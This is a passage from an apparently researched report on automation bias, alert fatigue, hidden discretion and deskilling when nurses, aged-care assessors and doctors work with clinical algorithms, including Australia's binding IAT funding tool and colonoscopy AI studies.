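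Tajima assumed the weights for experience and difficulty, based on theory and earlier research. In his model, novices rely on AI more by assumption, so the model isn't evidence that they do. He also cites the 2026 German analysis as showing that experienced clinicians are less susceptible to wrong advice, but the result he quotes is for their accuracy on all the images.

Only the starting level and the weight for accuracy come from fitting the model to data, collected from 3,502 laypeople who used a classifier to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again. In one of these experiments, people agreed with the classifier 64% of the time when it was designed to be 50% accurate and 66% when it was designed to be 80% accurate. If nurses behave similarly, they will follow a poor tool almost as readily as a good one. Tajima says the thresholds he calculates are illustrative and need testing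 on nurses.

People seem more likely to follow wrong advice when they trust the tool, and less likely when they trust their own judgment. In the first German analysis, people who thought the system more useful agreed with more of its errors. The researchers suggest that physicians may have resisted wrong advice better because they doubted their own diagnoses less, but the researchers didn't measure self-confidence. Women agreed with wrong advice less often than men (34.3% against 44.4%). The researchers hadn't expected this, and suggest that women may approach diagnostic decisions differently or be more critical of AI's recommendations.

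Wrong advice may do less harm when clinicians commit to an answer before seeing it, because they then have something to compare it with. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted medical images and then saw the AI's feedback. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. Wrong advice appears to have lowered accuracy more, by about 19 points, when it was shown beside the wound photographs. But the participants and images were different, and nobody in the feedback study saw the advice first, so this is only a hint that the order matters.

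In an Australian aged care assessment, the assessor examines the person and answers the questions before she sees the funding level, so she can form her own view first. But the IAT fills in some answers from an earlier screening, and she sees an entry such as "walks without help" before she has watched the person walk. The experiments apply fairly directly to those entries.

Explanations shown with AI advice have had inconsistent effects. They made little difference in the Ohio State study. In a study of radiologists by LMU Klinikum (2026), a Munich hospital, those who received the AI's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. DHInsights (2026) reports on a study of skin lesions, with primary care doctors and laypeople, in which explanations could do more harm than good in some situations. A well-written explanation may help someone find a flaw in the advice, or it may make bad advice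 more persuasive.

A plain warning about reliability may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's score on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. However, they may have relied less on ChatGPT's advice because they were relying on the other models' ratings.

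*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested hiding doubtful AI advice from clinicians. They made the right treatment decision 50% of the time when they saw inaccurate predictions and 55% when those predictions were withheld. But withholding them also made clinicians more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as reassurance. Clinicians who had used AI in practice did not show this increase.

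### A hundred patients

Whether advice does more good than harm depends on how often it is right, how often nurses follow it when it is wrong, and how well they would have done without it. The German figures can illustrate this for 100 patients and a tool that gives the right advice for 90 of them.

Suppose a nurse on her own is right 79.3% of the time, and her mistakes are independent of the tool's. With the tool, she accepts 39.4% of its wrong advice. An odds ratio of ten then implies that she is wrong in about 6% of cases where its advice is right.

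| | Errors on the 90 patients the tool gets right | Errors on the 10 it gets wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone | 18.6 | 2.1 | 20.7 |
| Nurse with advice she can reject | 5.5 | 3.9 | 9.4 |
| Nurse bound by the result | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The advice prevents about 13 errors and causes about two, so a nurse can be quite prone to automation bias and still make far fewer mistakes with the tool than without it. A nurse who is free to reject the advice does only slightly better than one who must accept it, because she also rejects some good advice. This comparison uses borrowed figures and assumes that the nurse who must accept the advice enters all her observations correctly. It may not hold for the IAT, whose accuracy nobody has published.

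At the same rates, a less accurate tool that is right for only 50 patients out of 100 leaves the nurse with about 23 errors, slightly more than she would make alone. This fits the German finding of no clear overall benefit. If the tool is right for about 56 patients, she makes about as many errors with it as without it.

Advice can also make a very good nurse less accurate. If she makes five errors per 100 patients unaided and follows wrong advice at the 29.1% rate of the trained participants, she makes an average of 2.9 errors on the ten patients the tool gets wrong. The advice reduces her total errors only if she makes no more than two on the other 90.

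Counting errors treats them all as equally serious. If the two new errors are missed emergencies and the 13 prevented ones are unnecessary blood tests, the tool may do more harm than good. With these figures, it does more harm than good if a new error is on average more than about seven times as bad as a prevented one. Assuming that the nurse and the tool make errors independently also favors the tool. At Ohio State, the algorithm had trouble with cases that nurses found easy, so a nurse alone might have got all ten of those patients right.

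### Ignoring the machine when it is right

Nurses can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss good advice. This often happens after many false alarms, when people start to respond late or not at all. It is known as alarm fatigue or alert fatigue. Maria, the home health nurse who began to delay her responses after three false alarms in a month, was showing early signs of it.

Frequent false alarms are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. In a hospital unit with 100 patients, two of whom are getting dangerously worse, an alert that catches both but also goes off for 18 of the others would be wrong nine times out of ten. A nurse who learned from experience that the alert is usually false would be correct. But if she then skipped half of the alerts at random, she would on average miss one of the two patients in danger.

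In this example, the ideal nurse would dismiss 18 out of 20 alerts after a quick look, so a high dismissal rate does not prove fatigue. Researchers would need to know what happened to the patients to tell good dismissals from bad ones.

Interviews give a sense of the problem but don't measure how common it is. In *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs*, a study of how AI might help when staff hand over patients after surgery, several participants said that existing alerts caused alarm fatigue. They didn't yet have the AI tool, but they expected nurses to ignore its flags unless the flags were very valuable.

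Tajima's simulation estimates how often clinicians could make errors by rejecting good advice. In one version of the model, a clinician who rejects the AI's advice relies on her own judgement, which may also be wrong. A clinician with ten years' experience doing an easy task would reject even a perfect tool about 43% of the time. If her own judgement is right 80% of the time, she would get a fifth of those cases wrong, for an overall error rate of 8.6%. Better software could not lower that rate unless she also learned to trust it more. The 43% depends on the same untested assumptions as the rest of the model.

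Trying to reduce one kind of error can increase another. The Ohio State researchers imagine a night nurse surrounded by alarms, most of them false, whose hospital gives her an AI dashboard to pick out the serious ones. It filters out false alarms well enough that she stops checking for herself. When it labels a patient low risk, she moves on, but it has missed a slow rise in his heart rate over several hours.

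Alert fatigue has little direct relevance to Australia's aged care assessors, who receive a funding level for each client and can't dismiss it. It matters more for hospital nurses who must respond to every alert, because a nurse who has made 18 wasted visits may expect to find nothing wrong on the nineteenth.

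## What changes in an assessment when the result cannot be changed?

A nurse who accepts wrong advice she was free to reject has made an error of judgement, but an Australian assessor who passes on a wrong funding level may have made none, because the law gives her no alternative. The law binds her only once the algorithm has run. Until then, she decides what to look at, which answer best fits what she saw and how carefully to check her entries. Knowing that she can't change the result may affect how she does all of this.

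### Steering the software

Some nurses have learned to get the result they want by choosing what they enter. The best account of this comes from NHS Direct, a telephone advice line that nurses staffed around the clock in England and Wales. A nurse picked a topic such as fever, asked the caller the questions on her screen and entered the answers. In most versions, the software then recommended anything from self-care to an emergency ambulance. *Nurses' views of using computerized decision support software in NHS Direct* (O'Cathain, Sampson and colleagues, 2004) describes interviews with 24 of these nurses at 12 sites in 2000.

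Nurses could generally override the recommendation by sending the caller to a more or less urgent service, but managers at some sites had banned them from choosing a less urgent one. "The company won't allow us to downgrade," one nurse said. Because those nurses were partly bound by the result, they resemble Australian assessors more than the participants in most experiments on automation bias do.

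As the nurses got to know the software, they learned to choose a topic and a route through the questions that led to the recommendation they already had in mind. One talked about "somehow making the guideline work for you". Another knew that the chest pain questions would produce an urgent recommendation straight away.

One interviewee described callers who report chest pain and then, after more questions, mention that they have just eaten a banana and been lying down. If the nurse opens the chest pain questions, the software may recommend an ambulance, and at a site that bans downgrading she has to follow that recommendation. If she opens the indigestion questions, it may recommend self-care. Either way, she makes the important decision before the software calculates anything. Choosing the indigestion questions may spare the caller an unnecessary trip to hospital or miss a heart attack.

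The nurses' second motive was to protect themselves. If something went wrong, it was safer to have given advice that matched the software's. This motive applies even to nurses who can override freely. Giving assessors an override would therefore not necessarily stop them from steering, especially if they had to justify each use of it. O'Cathain and colleagues didn't count how many nurses steered or compare sites that had the ban with sites that didn't.

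Steering also makes software look better than it is. If a nurse disagrees with the software on ten calls out of 100, steers eight of them and overrides two, the recorded agreement is 98% instead of 90%. O'Cathain and colleagues point out that the nurse's influence disappears from the record, and that the software's influence can be just as hard for the nurse to see. A nurse who believes she is steering the software may sometimes be repeating what it taught her, because nurses absorbed its questions until these felt like their own knowledge. One said she had used it "as a bible" for her first six months.

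Managers helped choose most of the interviewees, and nurses who had left were not interviewed. The researchers were surprised to find so little unhappiness with the software and suggested that unhappy nurses might have resigned. But nurses whom managers had put forward had little reason to exaggerate how they got around the system, so their descriptions of steering are fairly credible.

In 2001, NHS Direct replaced its three software systems with a single one designed to standardise what nurses told callers. When an MP asked the following year whether nurses could give only pre-set answers, the health minister Hazel Blears replied that they used their experience and expertise alongside the software (Hansard, 2002). Research on the new system supports her. In *Telephone triage, expert systems and clinical expertise*, Greatbatch, Hanlon and colleagues (2005) found that nurses used it in a range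 of ways and put their own expertise first. They concluded that management would have only limited success in standardising the service, partly because rules capture only some of what experts do.

### Could assessors steer the IAT?

No published account appears to exist of Australian assessors choosing their IAT answers to get a particular level. The assessor and delegate quoted by HelloCare said that some colleagues entered clinically inaccurate information, but not that they did it for this reason.

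Assessors would find it harder to steer the result than nurses did at NHS Direct. Every client gets the same questionnaire, so an assessor can't pick a more convenient topic, and she sees the funding level only after she has finalised her answers. For most of the first year in which the tool's result was binding, nobody outside the department could look up how much each compounding factor counted.

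The motive to steer the result is stronger, though, because an assessor who thinks a level is wrong can't override it in either direction. At two assessments a day, she would also complete more than 400 a year, enough to notice which answers tend to go with high levels. According to The Medical Republic, the department announced in June 2026 that it would show assessors more of how their answers contribute to the result. This should help an assessor find a mistaken entry, but it would also help anyone who wanted to steer the result.

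The priority category is easier for an assessor to influence, because the Aged Care Rules list the points. A widow who lives alone and has dementia scores two, which is medium priority. If the assessor also records an urgent need for home support, her score rises to four, which is high priority. Two honest assessors could disagree about whether her need is urgent, and nobody could tell from the record whether either had been thinking about the points.

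Other questions leave similar room for judgment. One asks whether a person's needs are already being met, and existing help affects the funding level. A man might cook every meal for his wife but be too worn out to keep doing it for long. An assessor who records her need for meals as unmet could be stretching the truth, or describing the household more accurately than a colleague who records it as met. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing revised its guidance on this question in two successive versions of its *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) User guide* (2026). Such revisions can change people's funding without any change to the algorithm, because they change which answer is correct.

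If steering became common, it could also distort the algorithm. The department says it used more than 200,000 assessments to inform later changes. Exaggerated answers would make older people look frailer than they are, and officials might respond by making the higher levels harder to reach. People whose assessors answered literally would then lose funding because other assessors had exaggerated. There is no evidence that this has happened.

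### Whether anyone keeps checking

An assessor can check whether her answers are accurate and whether the resulting level is enough for the person to live on safely. The second check is much less useful when the result is binding.

Suppose an assessor spends ten minutes after each visit working out what level she thinks the person needs. Over 100 visits she disagrees with the algorithm 20 times, and five of those disagreements turn out to come from wrong entries that someone can still correct. If she can freely override the algorithm, her 1,000 minutes could change 20 results, or one every 50 minutes. If she can't, they could change five, or one every 200 minutes. An assessor who is short of time could reasonably stop working out her own level. She would then also miss the five wrong entries, because she looked for them only when the algorithm's level surprised her.

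Nobody seems to have tested this argument about incentives on staff who are bound by an algorithm's result. The nearest observation is from NHS Direct, where one nurse told O'Cathain and colleagues that she found herself "just going through the motions" after many similar calls during an influenza outbreak. Her account shows that a nurse's attention can lapse, but she blamed repetition rather than a lack of authority, so it does not show that a binding rule has this effect.

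Other evidence suggests that clinicians, like Aitken, keep forming opinions they can't act on. Professional pride may be a major reason. Four of the NHS Direct nurses used the words "monkey" or "robot" for anyone who followed the software without thinking. Still, the researchers thought the active, critical nurse was partly an ideal that the interviewees did not always live up to.

A binding result could make assessors check their answers more carefully, because their answers are then the only way they can influence the level. Researchers could test this by having a second assessor revisit a sample of the same people and comparing the number of wrong entries before and after the result became binding. It is too late to collect the earlier data for Australia's IAT, but old audits may contain it.

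The assessor still makes some choices after the result. Once she accepts a Support at Home level, the software opens a list of services with most already ticked, including cleaning, nursing and transport. It leaves physiotherapy, podiatry and other allied health services unticked, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing expects the assessor to add any the person needs. If she forgets physiotherapy, the person has to ask for a review of their support plan to get it. Because the assessor can change the ticks, research on automation bias applies to them directly. An assessor who has got used to accepting the level may start to accept the ticks as well, though this too is untested.

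### The delegate as a second check

The department told the Senate that delegates are a check on assessors' work. Under its instructions, a delegate must read the whole client record, the assessment and the support plan before deciding. She can then agree or disagree with the assessor's recommendations, or send the assessment back.

In a small organisation the delegate might be the assessor herself. When she tries to approve an assessment she conducted, she sees a message that a different person should approve it, with a request to confirm that no other delegate is available. She can then press a "proceed" button.

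The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing lists a care level that is "not appropriate or sufficient" among its reasons for sending an assessment back. Officials may have had other types of care in mind, since a delegate can't raise an ongoing Support at Home level. But if an assessment comes back because the level looks too low, an assessor whose answers were all accurate can either return it unchanged or find an answer to change. The instruction could therefore encourage steering, even though it is meant to correct real mistakes.

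It is unclear whether the delegate decides the level at all. In October 2025 an official wrote in an internal email that delegates would make these decisions using the algorithm. But the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025), a notice required by the Aged Care Act, describes classification decisions for ongoing home support and ongoing residential care as automated, with delegates making only the remaining ones. For home support, the statement is closer to what happens, because the delegate cannot lawfully choose a level other than the algorithm's.

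### Who gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over the system. Elish argues that human operators can absorb blame and protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although a misleading indicator light had led them to believe that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

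The department's account of the assessor's job could make her look like the cause of a wrong level even when the rule is at fault. Atkinson described the assessor's decision as "to run the algorithm", and Pugh said that the tool is only as strong as the information entered. On that account, the assessor is responsible for all the information the algorithm uses, though she doesn't decide the level.

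Whether the department has blamed assessors is less clear than The Medical Republic's headline suggests. In the statement that prompted the headline, a spokesperson said that the algorithm relies on assessors documenting their advice first, and that they play a critical role in getting good results. The Medical Republic took this to mean that a wrong result "is the human assessor's fault", but the spokesperson hadn't said that. The outlet asked the department whether it had meant this and had received no answer by its deadline. Monique Ryan made the more important point that an assessor's input can be right and the algorithm's output entirely wrong, a possibility the department's statement did not address.

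A small flaw in the software comes closer to Elish's pattern. When the algorithm finds someone ineligible for home support, the screen prompts the assessor to override the result to a higher level. The department warns assessors not to do this, but the warning is in a user guide of more than 400 pages. In October 2025 officials planned to monitor overrides and take up improper ones with the assessor's employer, so an assessor who followed the prompt could get into trouble. No public report describes this happening, or an assessor being punished for a level the algorithm got wrong.

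The department's preparations left assessors little they could do about a wrong level. Officials expected to be asked what would happen if a client, assessor or delegate disagreed with the result. In a draft answer that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) later released, they explained how the algorithm works and said that the client could ask for a reconsideration, but offered no remedy to the assessor or the delegate.

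Reconsiderations can't settle whether the assessor or the algorithm is to blame either. The Medical Republic reports that by the time of the Senate hearing, the department had registered about 800 requests, finalised 181 and changed the decision in 24 of those, or 13%. If reviewers have to apply the same rules to the same kinds of answers, they can change a funding level only by changing an answer. Every successful request about a level would then look like an assessor's mistake, and a person whose answers were accurate would lose even if the rule was bad. A low success rate could therefore mean that the algorithm works well or that reviewers can't correct its faults.

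In Healthed, Laura Davy, a public policy lecturer at the Australian National University, describes "agency laundering", in which people distance themselves from a decision with moral consequences by attributing it to an algorithm. Officials who do this shift responsibility onto the software, whereas in a moral crumple zone it falls on the person using the software. Either way, an older person may not learn who chose the rule that reduced her care. The Arkansas nurses had lost the power to set the hours, so they were not engaging in agency laundering when they blamed the computer.

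### Hidden and open discretion

The NHS Direct nurses' behaviour fits what Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He wrote that teachers, police officers, social workers and other frontline staff effectively make public policy through their everyday decisions. As Davy summarises his argument, such work requires discretion because rules are always incomplete, resources are limited and every client is different. She concludes that without discretion an assessment can respond only to what the tool allows. But Lipsky didn't think that frontline staff always used their discretion well, and he described how they ration their time and use shortcuts that suit themselves better than their clients.

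If Lipsky is right, a binding result won't get rid of discretion, because assessors will use some of it when they choose their answers. A sympathetic observer might argue that an assessor who describes a frail man as slightly frailer than he is, so that he gets enough help to stay safely at home, has done what a good nurse should.

But she has done this only for him. Another man with identical needs may get a lower level because his assessor answers every question literally or hasn't worked out which answers matter, and he can't know that steering explains the difference. The first man's record is now false, and a care worker may rely on it when deciding how to lift him or whether to leave him alone. Because the assessor never wrote down her real reason, nobody can tell her if it was a bad one.

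If an assessor could openly override the result, she would enter accurate answers, choose a different level and explain why. A delegate could reject her explanation, and the department could count how often each assessor overrode the result and for which clients. She might still be biased or too generous, but others could notice.

Open discretion can be very uneven too. Pugh told the senators that in 2024–25, under the old system, assessors approved 20–25% of home care packages at level four, then the highest, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. He presented the gap as a sign of inconsistency, though differences in people's health might explain part of it. He could see the gap and ask about it. If assessors in a generous region instead chose their IAT answers to get higher funding levels, those answers would describe an unusually frail population, and the funding would look justified.

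## Does working under an algorithm wear away clinical skill?

Assessors who steer the algorithm, or resign over it, have first judged for themselves what the person needs. Since November 2025, the job hasn't required Australian assessors to make that judgment, and people often get worse at things they stop doing. No published study appears to have measured assessors' skill under a binding result. The closest evidence comes from doctors who used AI to help find growths in the bowel. Unlike the assessors, they were free to ignore the algorithm, and the results conflict.

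### How a skill could fade or never form

Clinicians who hand a task to a machine lose the chance to repeat it, have their mistakes corrected and consolidate what they know, according to accounts summarised in *Ontological deskilling*, an article about expertise in precision medicine.

Australian assessors no longer recommend how much help each person should get. If skills fade through disuse, they should lose their sense of how much help is enough long before they lose the ability to notice that someone is unsteady on their feet, which they still practise every day.

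The binding result has probably taken away less of the assessor's feedback, because she already received little. An assessor who recommended too little help in 2024 might have found out from a delegate, or from a colleague who reassessed the same person a year later. But she usually visited only once, and often she would never have heard what happened.

Beginners may never develop the skill. A nurse who became an assessor in 2026 has never set a level for anyone, so she has no such skill to lose. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with the term "never-skilling" for failing to develop an ability because AI does the thinking that would have built it. Researchers who tested this nurse now and again in 2030 might find no decline, so they would have to compare her with people who had learned to make the decision themselves.

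*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a clinician with long general experience can still be a beginner with a particular condition. A nurse who becomes an assessor after 30 years on surgical wards might then meet her first client with motor neurone disease. She would learn less from him if she never had to decide what he needed.

Berzin and Topol also describe "mis-skilling", in which people learn something wrong from a machine's errors. Suppose the IAT regularly gives too low a level to people with dementia who can wash and dress themselves. An assessor who sees that level 50 times may come to think of it as normal. She would then disagree with the tool less often, and officials might take this as a sign that the tool was accurate. This is a guess about assessors, but it is a reason not to treat a drop in staff complaints as proof of improvement.

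### Nineteen doctors in Poland

Colonoscopy is convenient for studying lost skill because doctors' performance is easy to score. A doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

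Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination. As part of a randomised trial, the software then turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before installation with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

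Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, the figure was 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

These doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and a study of mammograms in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. If that explanation is right, the doctors still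 had the skill but were using it less, and their performance might have recovered quickly.

The other results were less alarming. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed. The doctors found six cancers before the change and eight after it. Any additional growths they missed may therefore have been mostly less dangerous ones.

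#### What else changed that winter

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, argued in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that a heavier workload might explain the fall in detection. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its national bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres gave the freed appointments to people on their waiting lists. Busy doctors may hurry, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

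Differences between the patients in the two periods may also have affected detection. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The statistical adjustment covered both age and sex, but it grouped age only as under 60 or 60 and over. The reason for the examination was missing from the records of more than a third of the patients.

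The results on AI days are another reason for caution. With the software on, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. The difference could be chance. But an earlier trial found that this software raised detection by about a fifth, so one might have expected around 34%. Either the doctors' habits had deteriorated so much that the software couldn't make up for it, or something else that winter was lowering detection on all days.

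The fall also varied between centres, from 12 percentage points at the one with the highest starting rate (39.7%) to less than one at the one with the lowest (21.7%). Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Without the centre with the highest starting rate, their published counts give a fall from 24.7% to 20.2%, which chance could more easily explain.

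Including some centres that never installed AI would have been the best way to separate its effect from everything else. A later American study had this comparison, although it was designed to measure the benefit of AI rather than any loss of skill. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that researchers equipped 42 randomly selected veterans' hospitals with a similar tool and compared them with 97 others. Detection rose by four points at the equipped hospitals and fell slightly at the others, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. So detection can fall at hospitals without AI, though the American fall was much smaller than the Polish one.

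Some doctors accepted the Polish result but disputed its meaning. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, proposed that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may spend their attention on other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. The Polish study didn't measure those other tasks, so it can't support or refute the idea.

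Replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori called their work "hypothesis-generating" and said the field needed rigorous trials to test whether the effect was real.

### Norway and Japan found no decline

Mori also took part in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026). The trial followed 13 doctors as they worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase, and together they did 5,013. The researchers measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp, a growth on the bowel lining, of five millimetres or more.

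The six experienced doctors found a polyp in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after losing it. None of these differences was statistically significant. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. They seem to have kept more than half of the gain, but their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and both differences would raise the rate. Once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost exactly the same as at the start.

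The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points. Pedersen and colleagues also ignored polyps smaller than five millimetres, so if the Polish doctors mainly missed small growths, the Norwegian measure might not have detected the same problem.

The two studies also tested the doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would fit the view that the Polish doctors' effort changed more than their ability.

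*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. It covers 4,712 examinations from 2021 to 2023. Half were done without AI, and in these, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better over time, while weaker doctors stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

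| Study | Doctors | When they worked without AI | Unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19, all experienced | On alternate days or periods while AI was in use | Fell by 6 points |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced | After AI had been removed | No significant change |
| Okumura and colleagues | Strong and weak detectors, no novices | In rooms without AI, over three years | Did not decline |

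None of the three studies included complete beginners. Even the less experienced Norwegians had already done at least 100 colonoscopies. The studies therefore provide little evidence about never-skilling, which may be the greater danger.

The colonoscopy findings are also an imperfect guide to Australian assessors. A doctor who expects software to mark every growth may look less carefully. The IAT can't detect a bruise or a dirty kitchen, so the assessor has to keep looking. The Polish result is most relevant to the answers that the IAT fills in from an earlier screening, because those answers might discourage an assessor from looking for herself.

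Assessors might lose more in another respect. Doctors who used AI still decided what to remove from the bowel, and on some days they did everything themselves. Assessors bound by an algorithm never decide how much help someone gets. If disuse erodes skill, their ability to judge the right amount may decline, because they haven't practised it at work for a year. The colonoscopy studies didn't test a gap in practice like that.

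### Much worry, little measurement

Many published claims about deskilling are not based on tests of anyone's skill. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 papers on AI and the loss of medical skills, found by searching three databases and following up citations. Six reported interviews about people's attitudes and opinions, and the other 16 were reviews, conceptual articles, essays and opinion pieces. None of the 22, as the review describes them, tested clinicians before and after they used AI.

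They drew 17 concerns from these papers, including worse physical examination, poorer communication with patients and weaker clinical reasoning. Eight papers raised the concern about reasoning and judgement, but these don't amount to eight findings, particularly because several of the papers are reviews that draw on the same older ideas about automation.

The papers also disagree about whether over-reliance on AI causes deskilling or results from it. Both could be true, since a doctor who relies on a tool may lose confidence and then rely on it more. To find out, researchers would need to measure reliance and skill repeatedly in the same people.

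One interview participant argued that clinicians become experts through the number and difficulty of the cases they handle, not through years in the job. On that view, software that takes over routine cases also takes away training. A paper on pathology makes the similar point that if AI handles all the simple cases, future pathologists may never become fluent with the common ones.

Natali and colleagues searched for terms such as "deskilling" and "skills erosion". They could have missed studies that measured unaided performance without using those words, so more measurement probably exists than their 22 papers show. The journal accepted their review about a week before the Polish study appeared.

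A year later the evidence had improved only slightly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, based its main findings on nine studies. Of these, only the Polish study measured unaided skill after exposure to AI, and the review classed its result as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect. The review's single author chose the studies by judgement instead of including everything he found, and he did not include the Norwegian trial among the nine.

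### What is known about nurses

Nurses have described how they expect technology to affect their judgement, but this doesn't show that it has. Gardenier, Cramer and van Est (2025), in *Promoting User Involvement to Foster Technological Citizenship in the Digitizing Healthcare Domain*, analysed interviews with 11 nurses on a heart surgery ward in the Netherlands. A research team was testing a camera on the ward that continuously measures patients' heart rate and breathing and is meant to warn nurses when a patient gets worse.

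The nurses normally visited each patient three times a day to take these and other measurements. They mostly welcomed the camera, but valued the visits because seeing how a patient looked and talked helped them judge how he was doing. Many feared that with automatic measurement, nurses would stop visiting patients who didn't ask for anything. One nurse doubted that anything could take over "your clinical reasoning, your gut feeling".

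In this example, a nurse could lose practice without ever following the camera's advice, because she would spend less time looking at patients. Telephone assessments could affect Australian assessors in the same way. An assessor who works only by telephone gets no practice at watching people walk, whether or not she can change the funding level.

The interviews took place in 2023 and 2024, while the camera was still under development, so the nurses were predicting its effects. They came from one ward, and their median age was 27. They describe well how skill might be lost, but nobody tested their judgement before and after the camera arrived.

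In the two large American surveys, many nurses disagreed with algorithms or distrusted them. This suggests that many nurses still form their own opinions, but neither survey tested whether those opinions were as good as they had been before nurses began using the software.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, the allied health professionals who perform ultrasound scans, states that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in their field. It bases its concern on studies of other kinds of imaging and on general theory about people and machines. It also warns that trainees who learn to measure only with AI may never be able to tell when it is wrong.

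Nursing schools could in principle be the first to notice never-skilling, but most papers on generative AI in nursing education are about other issues. Of 119 papers that Hartin and Baretta reviewed, 100 mainly treated AI as a tool for producing text and a threat to academic integrity. Only 12 discussed how students form an identity as nurses, and six discussed moral agency, the capacity to act on one's own view of what is right. Teaching students not to cheat with a chatbot may not prepare them for an employer who tells them to accept a score they think is wrong.

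Hartin and Baretta also criticise the papers they reviewed for overlooking tools such as sepsis alerts. This gap is partly due to their own method, because they excluded papers that dealt only with AI that doesn't generate text. The excluded papers may cover how students learn to work with alerts.

Researchers could still run a rough test on Australian assessors if the scripts and results of the 2022 trial with actors survive. They could repeat the same visits with current assessors and ask each for her own view of the right level before she sees the algorithm's. They couldn't be sure any difference came from the binding rule, because the workforce has changed since then, but they would at least be measuring judgement instead of asking assessors whether they think they have lost it.

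### What people learn from a tool

Working with software can also teach people. The strong Japanese doctors who improved in rooms without AI may have learned from working in the rooms with it. When software marks a patch of bowel, the doctor can look at it straight away, decide whether it is a growth, and later check her decision against the laboratory's report while she still remembers what she saw.

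Pedersen and colleagues predicted that doctors' improvement with AI would last after they took it away, but it mostly didn't once they accounted for differences between the doctors. The less experienced doctors clearly performed better with the tool, but there was no firm evidence that they had learned from it. Some of them did very few colonoscopies in the last phase (one did only 14), so the trial could have missed a modest lasting benefit.

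The NHS Direct nurses who absorbed their software's questions probably also learned from them. A list of questions about a feverish baby could teach a nurse who had never worked with children what to ask, and she would remember it if the computer failed. But O'Cathain and colleagues relied on the nurses' own accounts and didn't test how they performed without the software.

The IAT could have a similar benefit. An assessor who regularly uses its depression scale may become better at recognising depression in people who don't complain of it. A questionnaire can also keep her from forgetting to ask about continence when the conversation is going well. The government could keep these benefits without requiring her to accept the funding level.

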